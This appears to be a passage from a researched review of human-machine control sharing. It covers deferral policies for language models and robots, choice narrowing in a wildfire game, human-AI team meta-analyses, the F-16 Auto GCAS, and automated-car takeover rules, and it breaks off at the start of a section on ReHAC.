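- **Fixed rules**, which always use the expert, always use the machine, or toss a coin at every step.
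- **Tuned random**, which calls the expert with a fixed probability chosen in rehearsal.
- **Confidence**, which calls the expert when the machine's network has no clear favourite among the possible actions. There are five versions, such as the highest probability or the gap between the top two.
- **Novelty detection**, which calls the expert when a state looks unlike those seen in training.
- **Learned policies**, which use reinforcement learning to decide who acts.

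The learned policies were trained on the test tasks with the real expert, so their results are an estimate of what an ideal policy could achieve. No learned policy was tested under the same restrictions as the other methods.

### How far the methods fell short

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Methods tuned in rehearsal did best in 14, and a fixed rule did best in the other five. Tuned random calling beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, even though it doesn't use the state.

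Confidence did better than novelty detection in 10 environments. This may be weak evidence about novelty as a signal, which helped when ThriftyDAgger combined it with risk. The novelty detector ran on its default settings. According to the appendix, the machine also yields when the detector's anomaly score is low, which would mean asking for help in familiar states. If the program does this, it could explain the poor results.

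The best ordinary methods came close to the learned policies only in two grid worlds and a climbing game. When the robot arm packed pairs of boxes, even the weakest learned policy scored 0.83, against 0.73 for the best ordinary method. In the other four robot tasks, the learned policies scored at least 21% to 40% higher. The true gap could be larger, since reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy.

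To find the cause, Danesh and colleagues replaced parts of the ordinary methods with ideal versions. Choosing the threshold on the real test tasks instead of in rehearsal helped noticeably in only two games. Replacing the threshold rule with a learned policy helped substantially in 10 environments. They conclude that single-threshold rules are too simple.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The learned policies are more flexible, but they also practised with the expert on the test tasks, so some of their advantage may come from that practice. A fair test would require training an equally flexible policy only on the rehearsal.

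The machine's confidence seems to leave out useful information. In 15 environments, learned policies did better with direct access to the state of the task than with only the machine's internal signals. A machine that trained alone was not rewarded for learning when an expert would do better.

### When the experts have a queue

Danesh and colleagues list the constant values of *c* and α as a limitation. A doctor with an empty waiting room can take a case with little disruption, but the same case is more disruptive when it delays five others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how the charge should depend on the queue.

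In their system, a language model answers questions and can send any of them to a pool of experts. To judge how reliable an answer is, the system has the model answer 20 times and counts how many of the answers agree. At each round, the cost is

$$c_{\text{hold}}\, B + c_{\text{exp}}\, A + c_e\, (1-A)(1-Y)$$

*B* is the number of questions waiting. *A* is 1 if the system defers the new question and 0 if not, and *Y* is 1 if the model's answer is right. The experts are always right. A wrong answer from the model costs *c*_e, a deferral costs *c*_exp, and every waiting question costs *c*_hold per round.

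Let *M*(*B*) be the full cost of deferring one more question, including the extra waiting it causes. If *h* is the probability that the model's answer is right, the best policy defers when

$$h < 1 - \frac{M(B)}{c_e}$$

If *M* were constant, this would be Chow's rule for a classifier that may abstain. Here *M* grows with the queue, so the system accepts less reliable answers when the experts are busy.

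The main experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a deferral and 0.03 to each round of waiting, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. If the last question of the day is deferred when no others are waiting, it will wait about 2 rounds on average, which adds 0.06 to the deferral penalty and brings the total to 0.31. The system should therefore defer unless its answer is at least 69% likely to be right. Behind four other questions, the last question would wait about 13 rounds, and the threshold falls to 35%. Behind seven, it falls to 9%. The thresholds are lower still earlier in the day, because a deferred question also delays those that come after it.

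### What ignoring the queue costs

Saketos and colleagues tested this on 50,000 questions drawn from medical entrance exams. They compared two programs that learn the model's reliability in the same way. One uses the full cost of deferral, and the other uses only the fixed 0.25 and ignores the queue unless it is full. The table gives their regret, the extra cost compared with the best policy:

| Chance that the experts finish a question in a round | Regret with the full cost | Regret with the fixed cost |
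|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |
| 35% | 39 | 3,074 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 42 | 42 |

When the experts finish every question immediately, no queue forms and the programs behave identically. At 20%, the program with the fixed cost loses as much as it would from 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a sensible designer with slow experts would set the fixed price above 0.25. Another test came closer to that case by using a constant threshold that the researchers had tuned in advance to account for the queue. It used competition mathematics questions and a model whose agreement score nearly matched its real accuracy. Over 100,000 questions, the constant threshold's regret was 9,785, against 102 for a rule that used the same scores but adjusted to the queue. A better constant was possible, because the researchers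 tuned theirs as if every level of agreement were equally common.

The penalties also determine how many questions the experts get. In a synthetic test where the penalty for a wrong answer was 2, the system deferred 49% of questions when deferring had no penalty, 19% when the penalty was 1 and none when it was 3. The share of correct answers fell from 90% to 80% to 68%. Raising the penalty for waiting also sent fewer questions to the experts and let more wrong answers through.

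### Learning from the cases that experts see

The system has to learn how reliable the model is at each level of agreement, but it finds out whether an answer was right only after an expert reviews the question. If it defers too little, it stops learning. For example, if the model's first few answers at some level are right by luck, a system that relies on this record accepts all later answers at that level without review and never discovers that the model is less reliable than its record suggests. In 100 runs of one experiment, the regret of such a system ranged from 11 to 10,658.

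The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues therefore assumes the lowest accuracy for the language model that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so it defers more at first and less as evidence accumulates. With *K* levels and *T* questions, its regret grows no faster than √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors, and the researchers prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Pessimism about the language model works similarly to the lane-driving algorithm's optimism about drivers it had rarely seen, since both lead the system to collect the data it lacks.

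A machine can also stop consulting an expert too early. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, consider experts whose answers are useful after correction, such as a forecaster who always predicts temperatures a little too high. While the machine is still learning the correction, the expert's advice looks worse than it is. If the machine stops consulting the expert at that point, it never learns to use the advice.

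The queue model still simplifies in ways that would matter in a hospital. It uses the datasets' reference answers as the experts' answers, so its experts never make mistakes, however long the queue. Every waiting question carries the same penalty per round, although a patient with sepsis can't wait as long as one with a rash. The deferral policy also can't control the order in which the experts take the cases.

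## Narrowing a person's choices instead of taking control

When a hospital queues cases for its doctors, either the machine or a doctor makes each decision alone. They can also share a decision, with the machine ruling out some actions and the person choosing from the rest. In 2025, Straitouri and colleagues tested such a system with 1,600 people. Their earlier driving scenarios had used only simulated humans.

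With narrowing, a person makes every move but can't pick an action that the machine rates as very poor, so they don't have to judge when to trust the machine. Most decision aids instead offer advice that a person may ignore, which helps only if the person can tell good advice from bad.

### How the machine builds the set

Suppose a forest fire is burning on four tiles of a map, and the player can put out one of them. An AI agent, trained in advance, estimates how many more tiles will burn after each choice. The system rescales these estimates so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It always keeps the best action, and keeps any other action *a* that satisfies

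$$\tilde q(s,a) + W \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here *q̃* is the rescaled value, and *W* is a small random boost, the same for every action in that step. The parameter ε lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much choice the person has. If we ignore *W*, the player may choose these tiles:

| Tile | Expected loss | Rescaled value | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
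| B | 21 | 0.95 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 24 | 0.8 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 40 | 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

The player can choose any option at ε = 1, but only the machine's top-ranked option at ε = 0, which puts the machine in control.

Apart from *W* and the person making the final pick, this is the tolerance rule of the 2018 lunar lander copilot, with ε in place of α. It has the same weakness of not accounting for how much is at stake. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that varying ε with the state might work better.

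The machine's estimates, like a chess engine's, also assume that it will make all the later decisions itself. This should matter little when ε is small, because the person's later choices then stay close to the machine's.

### Finding a good setting

The best ε depends on how people choose from the sets, so the only way to find it is to let people play. Straitouri and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler who doesn't know which slot machine pays best has to divide a limited number of plays among them. Here each value of ε is a slot machine, and each play is a full game by one person.

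There are infinitely many values of ε, so the search relies on similar values giving similar results. The random boost ensures that they do. Without it, tile B would be unavailable at ε = 0.049 and available at 0.051, and the average score could jump between the two. In the experiment, the boost *W* was the absolute value of a normally distributed number with a standard deviation σ of 0.01. Tile B would therefore be available about 5% of the time at ε = 0.03, 32% of the time at 0.04, and always from 0.05 upwards.

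The researchers prove that the average total reward changes by at most *L* times the change in ε, where

$$L = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\; r_{\max}}{\sigma \sqrt{\pi}\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*r*_max is the largest possible gain or loss in one step, and γ is a discount that gives later steps slightly less weight. With the paper's values of σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, *L* is about 1.6 million times *r*_max, which is useless in a game with 100 tiles. The paper sets *L* to 150 for the search.

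The search first splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tries the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75, in four games. It drops any interval whose average falls short of the best by more than (2 + *L*/2) times the interval's length. It then halves the remaining intervals and plays four times as many games at each new midpoint. With *L* = 150, the permitted shortfall is 38.5 points in the first round and halves with each later round. The search therefore discards only clearly bad settings at first and plays its later games near the best.

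Straitouri and colleagues tested the search on the results of their experiment after people had finished playing. For the same number of games, it got closer to the best setting than a method that spread its games evenly over 100 intervals. But the run they show in detail had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people played, so it must have reused some results. Their theorem on how fast the search improves gives no guarantee for these tests, because its allowance for failure exceeds 100% with the fourfold increase in games that the tests used. The evidence that the search works therefore comes only from these trials.

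### The wildfire game

The map is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. A healthy tile has one to nine trees, and at each step every burning neighbour has a 10% chance per tree of setting it alight. A tile with five trees and two burning neighbours therefore catches fire 75% of the time. The player puts out one burning tile per step, which becomes burnt and can't catch fire again. Other burning tiles go out by themselves after three steps. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

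The machine was a neural network trained on 150,000 games that it played alone. Before the main experiment, 30 volunteers played 200 games without help, and the researchers used the results to build simulated players. The simulated players did best with ε below 0.3, so the main experiment tested that range in steps of 0.01 and higher values in larger steps.

The 1,600 participants, recruited online, each completed a tutorial and played ten games, for 16,000 games in total. The system randomly assigned them games with different values of ε, with 400 games per setting, and greyed out the burning tiles that participants couldn't choose. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the top 10% earned double. The games at ε = 1 show how people play without help.

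People did best with ε between 0.08 and 0.12. Their reward was 29.65% higher than that of unaided players and 2.31% higher than the machine's. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so these percentages are reductions in damage. For every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the machine lost about 72 and supported players about 70. Several other values of ε also beat the machine alone, but when players had too much freedom, their performance fell back towards the unaided level.

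Straitouri and colleagues report that the whole distribution of results was better for supported players than for the machine, so the improvement did not come with more frequent heavy losses.

The lead over the machine is less certain than the lead over unaided players. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.01, but they chose the best range of ε from the same games they used to measure its lead, and the highest of several noisy averages is likely to be too high. They grouped the settings below 0.3 into about six ranges, and a standard correction for picking the best of six would raise the p-value to 0.06. New games at ε = 0.1 would give a fairer test.

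### What the person added

The machine alone would have achieved a 28% improvement, and the person's help raised it to 30%. Since a map has only 100 tiles, the person contributed less than two tiles per game.

Players and machine saw the same map, so this contribution didn't come from private information. To beat the machine, players must have chosen better, on average, than the machine would have from the same options. They may have done so by choosing well between options with similar estimates. In the example, the machine's estimates for tiles A and B differ by a single tile. If such estimates are typically off by two or three, the machine can choose between A and B little better than chance, but it can safely rule out D. A person who notices a dense patch of trees behind B may choose better between the two, even if the same person would sometimes pick D when playing alone.

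The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a person may not be necessary. A program could choose from the same sets using a simple rule, such as putting out the fire whose healthy neighbours have the most trees. If it also did better than the machine, the machine would only need a better way of breaking ties. The researchers simulated players that followed such rules, but used the simulations to choose which settings to test. More training might also have given the machine the missing 2%.

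Narrowing doesn't save the person any time, since they still make every decision. Straitouri and colleagues include no control cost in their objective. If they subtracted a penalty for the player's time, the machine alone would score higher whenever the penalty for a game exceeded the value of the one or two tiles that the player saves. A designer who wanted to protect people's freedom could instead penalise each option removed, which would favour a higher ε. The researchers recorded players' moves and scores, but not how players felt about the greyed-out tiles.

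In a dangerous situation, the set protects against the person's mistakes but not the machine's. Part of the motivation for the system is that people may know things a machine doesn't, such as what a patient told the doctor. But a machine that lacks this information may remove the right treatment from the set, and the doctor can't put it back. The wildfire game can't show how often this would happen. Straitouri and colleagues say high-stakes uses would need more work on safety.

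### Why the result is unusual

A person and a machine together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a value of −0.23 means the combination scores 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone.

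On average, the combination of human and AI did worse than whichever party did better alone, with a difference of −0.23. It did better than humans alone, with a difference of +0.64, so the AI usually helped people.

The result depended on who was better:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better party (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
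| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 of the 370 measured effects and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to follow the AI.

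The wildfire game belongs to the least promising group, since players chose from fixed options and the machine was much better than they were, yet the combination came out slightly ahead. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, so they could reject good advice and make a serious mistake. With a narrowed set, a person can still choose badly, but only among actions the machine rates nearly as good as the best. This may explain the difference, though the researchers didn't compare narrowed sets with ordinary advice in the same game.

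The players also saw how the fire spread after each move, feedback that most people in the earlier experiments lacked. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included experiments where people learned whether their answers were right. The average effect was +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was wider, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies varied the feedback itself, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Unaided players saw the fire spread too, so feedback can't explain why supported players outperformed them, but it may have helped supported players beat the machine.

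### Newer systems, similar losses

More capable AI has not removed the average loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026, they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effects in 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded.

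Human-AI combinations performed better, relative to the better of the two alone, when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the case for giving each decision to whoever is better at it. But Vaccaro and colleagues looked for many such patterns without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

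The agents that compiled the new figures may also have made mistakes. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from another company checked separate samples and agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts. It found no wrong numbers in the results it checked.

Averages like these can also hide rare but very harmful mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of the 2024 analysis, notes that a person who prevents such mistakes may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate and costs less. It proposes scoring each kind of error by its expected cost, as a triage policy does with its environment cost.

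## Emergency transfers of control in fighter aircraft and automated cars

Engineers wrote the triage policies in this section as fixed rules rather than having a program learn them from data. These policies matter because people's lives were at risk, whereas a bad move in the wildfire game only burned a few tiles on a screen. A fighter pilot who blacks out in a dive may have only seconds to live. The fighter takes control from the pilot, while an automated car hands control to a person who may have been reading a moment earlier.

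### Why warnings were not enough

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. They may be disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious because a tight turn has drained the blood from their brain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes cause 75% of deaths in the F-16, an American fighter.

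The US Air Force first tried warning the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 received six different warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and some systems gave them so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control instead. The laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin worked on it for nearly three decades, and F-16s have flown with it since 2014.

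### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS continuously calculates where the aircraft would go if a recovery started now. Mark Skoog's 2009 NASA slides, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, divide this path into a short delay, the manoeuvre itself and a straight climb. During the manoeuvre, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight.

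The aircraft also carries a digital map of ground heights. The program collects the map points in an area ahead, groups them by distance and keeps the highest point in each group. These points form a side profile of the worst terrain the aircraft could meet. The pilot keeps control as long as the predicted recovery path stays above this profile. If the path touches the profile, the autopilot takes over, pulls up until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground, then gives control back.

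A fixed trigger height would not work nearly as well. Ignoring the time it takes to level the wings, an aircraft that pulls *n* g out of a dive at speed *v* and angle θ follows roughly an arc of a circle. The height it loses is about

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 g, an aircraft in a 10-degree dive at 300 knots loses about 30 feet. In a 55-degree dive at 650 knots, it loses about 4,000 feet. A trigger at 4,000 feet would interrupt every low-level flight, and a trigger at 500 feet would be far too late for the steep dive. The F-22, another American fighter, nevertheless has a simpler version of the system that uses a preset height and doesn't scan the terrain.

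### How long the machine waits

The designers measured urgency as available reaction time, which is the time left before a recovery would be too late to clear the ground. They then had to find out how early a takeover would annoy pilots. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped to identify recoveries they had started sooner or later than they meant to. The time between the pilots' limit and the last moment a recovery would work became known as the "nuisance budget".

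According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, pilots did not want to go below about 1.5 seconds, so the designers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. The magazine describes the 1.5 seconds as time to impact, but it only makes sense as reaction time, because an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact in the steep dive described above would be about 1,350 feet up and would need 4,000 feet to recover.

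A pilot who intended to pull up would nearly always have done so before the last 0.8 seconds, so the delay is evidence that something is wrong. The rule therefore doesn't depend on measuring whether the pilot is conscious.

Late takeovers leave little room for error, and the crews who tested the system approached the limit gradually. They simulated every run first, began with at least 4 seconds of reaction time, and then tried 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they felt uncomfortable. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery*, an article from the Air Force's Air Combat Command, that the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by the end of the test programme in 2010.

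### A very high price on machine control

Skoog lists three design criteria in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose is to prevent collisions, but this is the last of its criteria. The first criterion allows a takeover only if there is reasonable certainty that it won't make matters worse. The second, as Shapiro explains, requires that pilots remain free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interruption.

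The second criterion acts as a very high control cost on the machine. Suppose a crash counts as a loss of 1,000, and the chance that a diving pilot will fail to pull up is 1 in 10,000 with five seconds of reaction time left, 5% with 1.5 seconds left, and 90% with half a second left. The expected losses from leaving the pilot in control are then 0.1, 50 and 900. If the control cost were 1 per takeover, the machine should act at 1.5 seconds. If it were 100, the machine should wait until half a second is left, even though this treats an unnecessary takeover as only a tenth as bad as a crash.

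Auto GCAS waits to take over until another moment of human control could have irreversible consequences. Waiting does little harm as long as the recovery still works. Similarly, the medical method of Joshi and colleagues can put off deferring to the clinician while the clinician could still repair the harm.

A strict ranking is more severe than a control cost, because a large enough benefit can outweigh a cost. But the ranking also helps safety, since pilots can switch off a system that annoys them. Auto GCAS could have prevented 98% of past ground collisions, according to its designers. Suppose another version would prevent 99.9%, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on a tenth of flights. If the danger is the same on all flights, that version prevents only about 90% of collisions, fewer than a 98% version that always stays on. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots,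 who said they trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms.

An automatic system in a fighter can wait so long before taking over only because the aircraft can pull up so hard. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) considers a version for light aircraft, whose autopilots generally command less than 2 g. By the formula above, a 2 g recovery loses four times as much height as a 5 g recovery from the same dive. The system therefore has to take over earlier, when a competent pilot may still be planning to pull up. LeClair and colleagues found few unnecessary takeovers in 53 test flights, and suggest that a choice of escape routes, such as turning away from a hill, can partly make up for the weaker pull.

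### What the pilot can still do during a recovery

The first test version let the pilot override the autopilot at any time. The engineers changed this because an override of 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, according to Skoog, who is quoted in a list of aviation hazards kept by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. That is plausible, because an aircraft in the steep dive described above falls about 270 feet in 0.3 seconds.

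The engineers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder than the autopilot does. They can also end the recovery by using a switch at the base of the control stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. This design makes it hard for a confused pilot to disrupt the recovery by accident while still letting a pilot who thinks the autopilot is wrong stop it.

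The pilot can add to the autopilot's pull, so control does not pass entirely to the system. In the system's first save, during a steep attack on a ground target in late 2014, the pilot helped by pulling 7 g. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he recovered at 1,680 feet, about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have managed alone. The same article quotes an official who puts the recovery at just over 500 feet, so the size of the pilot's contribution is uncertain.

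### An unconscious student over Arizona

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country was practising dogfighting with the Arizona Air National Guard. He entered a turn of more than 8 g and lost consciousness. According to the student's account in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, his vision usually narrowed gradually under high g, but this time he had no warning.

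The instructor, in another F-16, saw the jet fall and called on the radio for the student to recover. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, quotes heights and speeds for the next few seconds:

| Event | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| First call to recover | 12,320 | 587 |
| Second call, two seconds later, in a 55-degree dive | 10,800 | 613 |
| Third call, almost two seconds later, as Auto GCAS takes over | 8,760 | 652 |

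The aircraft rolled upright and pulled up. The student woke to hear the word "recover", was confused for about a second, then saw the ground approaching and began to pull as well, but the recovery had already started. Shapiro gives the lowest height as just under 4,400 feet, so the aircraft lost over 4,300 feet after the takeover if both heights use the same reference level. The formula gives about 4,000 feet, not counting the roll.

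A warning would probably have failed here, since the student didn't react to the first two calls. The lock on roll may have mattered too, because for a moment he was awake at the controls but didn't know what was happening. The instructor couldn't tell at first whether the student or the machine had saved the aircraft. They found out from the cockpit recording after the flight.

Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path, regardless of the pilot's condition. If this student had stayed unconscious, the system would presumably have had to act again at the next descent. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues list the option of leaving the autopilot on until the pilot disengages it, which avoids handing control to someone who can't use it.

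### Counting the saves

Official totals of the pilots and aircraft saved by Auto GCAS differ. An Air Force Research Laboratory article, written after July 2020 and before the summer of 2022, gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The laboratory's undated summary page gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

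The most recent total that can be dated, from 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s. It appears in EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*, which takes the F-22 cases from the Air Force Safety Center. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, an Air Force caption by Teichmann (2026), describes continuing upgrades in April 2026 but gives no new total.

The number of F-22 saves depends on what counts as a save. In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled almost upside down and dived at about 600 miles per hour, and the system pulled the aircraft out about 2,600 feet above the ground. In March 2021, it took over from a pilot who had lost sight of another aircraft during a practice fight over the Pacific. In December 2016, however, it only sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered unaided. That aircraft was 1,540 feet above the sea and descending at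 9,400 feet per minute, which left nearly ten seconds before impact. The Safety Center counts all three cases, reasoning that the 2016 pilot was disoriented and probably wouldn't have noticed the danger. Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaska case.

Counting a save requires judging whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt about this for the unconscious student, but it is harder to tell when a conscious pilot was already pulling up. The number of lives saved is also less certain than the number of aircraft, because pilots sometimes eject. The Air Force predicted from past accidents that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. At that ratio, 11 saved aircraft would mean about 8 lives saved rather than 12.

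A count of saves also leaves out the crashes that still happened. Air Combat Command's *F-16CM Thunderbird Accident Investigation Released* reports that Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds display team lost consciousness during practice in April 2018 and died when his F-16 hit the ground. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the December 2023 crash of an F-16 near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea to the failure of the unit that combined satellite and inertial navigation. These crashes count against Auto GCAS only if it was fitted, switched on and working. But the second shows a weakness that any such system would have, because it can't compare the aircraft's path with a map without accurate position data.

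Better evidence would be the rate of ground collisions per flight hour before and after 2014, for aircraft with and without the system. Pete Mapes, the Air Force doctor and pilot whose research helped get Auto GCAS adopted, made the same criticism of an earlier study of the accidents, which lacked the flying hours needed to calculate a rate. A laboratory expert says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the newer F-16s, but he gives no rate.

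A rate would also reflect any change in how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may take more risks. The cockpit display adds to this concern because it shows two arrows that move together as a takeover approaches, which a pilot could use to fly closer to the ground than before. If pilots did this, the number of saves would rise even though flying had become no safer.

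### Handing a car to someone who was not driving

Auto GCAS can act in a fraction of a second because the autopilot is always ready. A person in an automated car has to look up, put down whatever they are holding, understand the traffic and find the controls.

In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of this kind of transfer. On average, drivers first intervened about 2.7 seconds after the car's request or the start of the critical event. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

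Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone, had been looking away from the road, or were taking over for the first time in the experiment. They took over faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. Age had no consistent effect. Takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little.

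Drivers responded faster in more urgent situations, so takeover time partly reflects how quickly people think they need to act. Without urgency, they can take a very long time. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 people asked to take over when nothing was wrong took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

Drivers who take over quickly may also drive badly. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds to take over before they reached an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in their simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane after automation switched off. The average of 2.7 seconds is therefore a measure of when people start to drive, and a poor guide to when they drive normally again.

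### Ten seconds, then stop

United Nations Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. It came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to respond.

When an automated car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car may begin to stop itself, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, it can begin stopping immediately. It slows down with its hazard lights on, generally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer itself.

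For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at the permitted rate, so it must issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead.

Ten seconds is longer than most of the average takeover times in the 2019 analysis, but shorter than the slowest. It is also much shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers needed to steady their steering. The regulation requires the car to stop if the driver doesn't respond, but it has no comparable rule for drivers who respond in time and then drive badly.

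### What a switching cost leaves out

The lane-driving algorithm applies the same penalty to a switch in either direction and makes it immediately. That is realistic for a switch to Auto GCAS, but not for a switch to a person who has been reading.

Suppose the car is approaching roadworks that it handles badly. The expected cost is 5 if the car drives, 1 if a driver who has settled in does, and 6 if the driver has only just taken over. With 4 seconds' warning, 80% of drivers take over in time, and the rest hit something at a cost of 10. Asking for help then has an expected cost of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, so the car should carry on alone. With a minute's warning, 99% of drivers take over and settle in, and the car stops safely for the other 1% at a cost of 3. The expected cost of asking falls to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, so the car should ask.

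With a fixed switching cost, the model can't recommend early handovers and reject late ones. If it uses the settled driver's cost of 1, it will recommend a handover whenever the switching cost is below 4 and never when it is above 4, however much warning there is. Raising the switching cost to prevent late handovers would also prevent the early ones that make the road safer.

Two changes would fix this. First, the model must treat asking for help and receiving it as separate events, with the machine still driving in between. In the drone framework, a takeover attempt can fail, but an agreed handover always succeeds within one 0.1-second step. The whole flight lasts 3 seconds, about as long as an average takeover in a car. Second, the state must include how long the person has been driving since taking over. Straitouri and colleagues' simulated driver fails to notice cars when taking over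 but recovers after a single step, whereas real drivers may need more than half a minute.

Both changes make learning harder. With steps of one second, a model might need 10 stages for a pending request and 40 for a driver who is settling in, plus one for a settled driver and one for a machine driving with no request pending. That makes 52 possibilities for every road situation, compared with two in the lane-driving algorithm. Most of the new ones describe people who have just taken over, and the algorithm can learn about those only by handing control to people who aren't ready.

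## Language-model agents that choose whether they or a person act next

A language-model agent can usually wait for a person to reply, whereas an automated car needs its driver within seconds. The agent works in steps, such as searching an encyclopedia or editing a file, and a person could take any of those steps instead. In *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a triage policy, ReHAC, to decide whether the agent or a person takes the next step.

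### ReHAC and its charge for each human step

One of the questions was whether the Seven Days Battles or the Battle of Manila came first. On its own, the agent, an early version of ChatGPT, found the date of the Seven Days Battles, then found several battles of Manila and answered "unknown". Under ReHAC, the agent did the two searches and a human took the last step. The human noticed that every possible date for Manila was later, and answered correctly.

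The policy is a small language model that learns from the score

$$R = T - \lambda C$$

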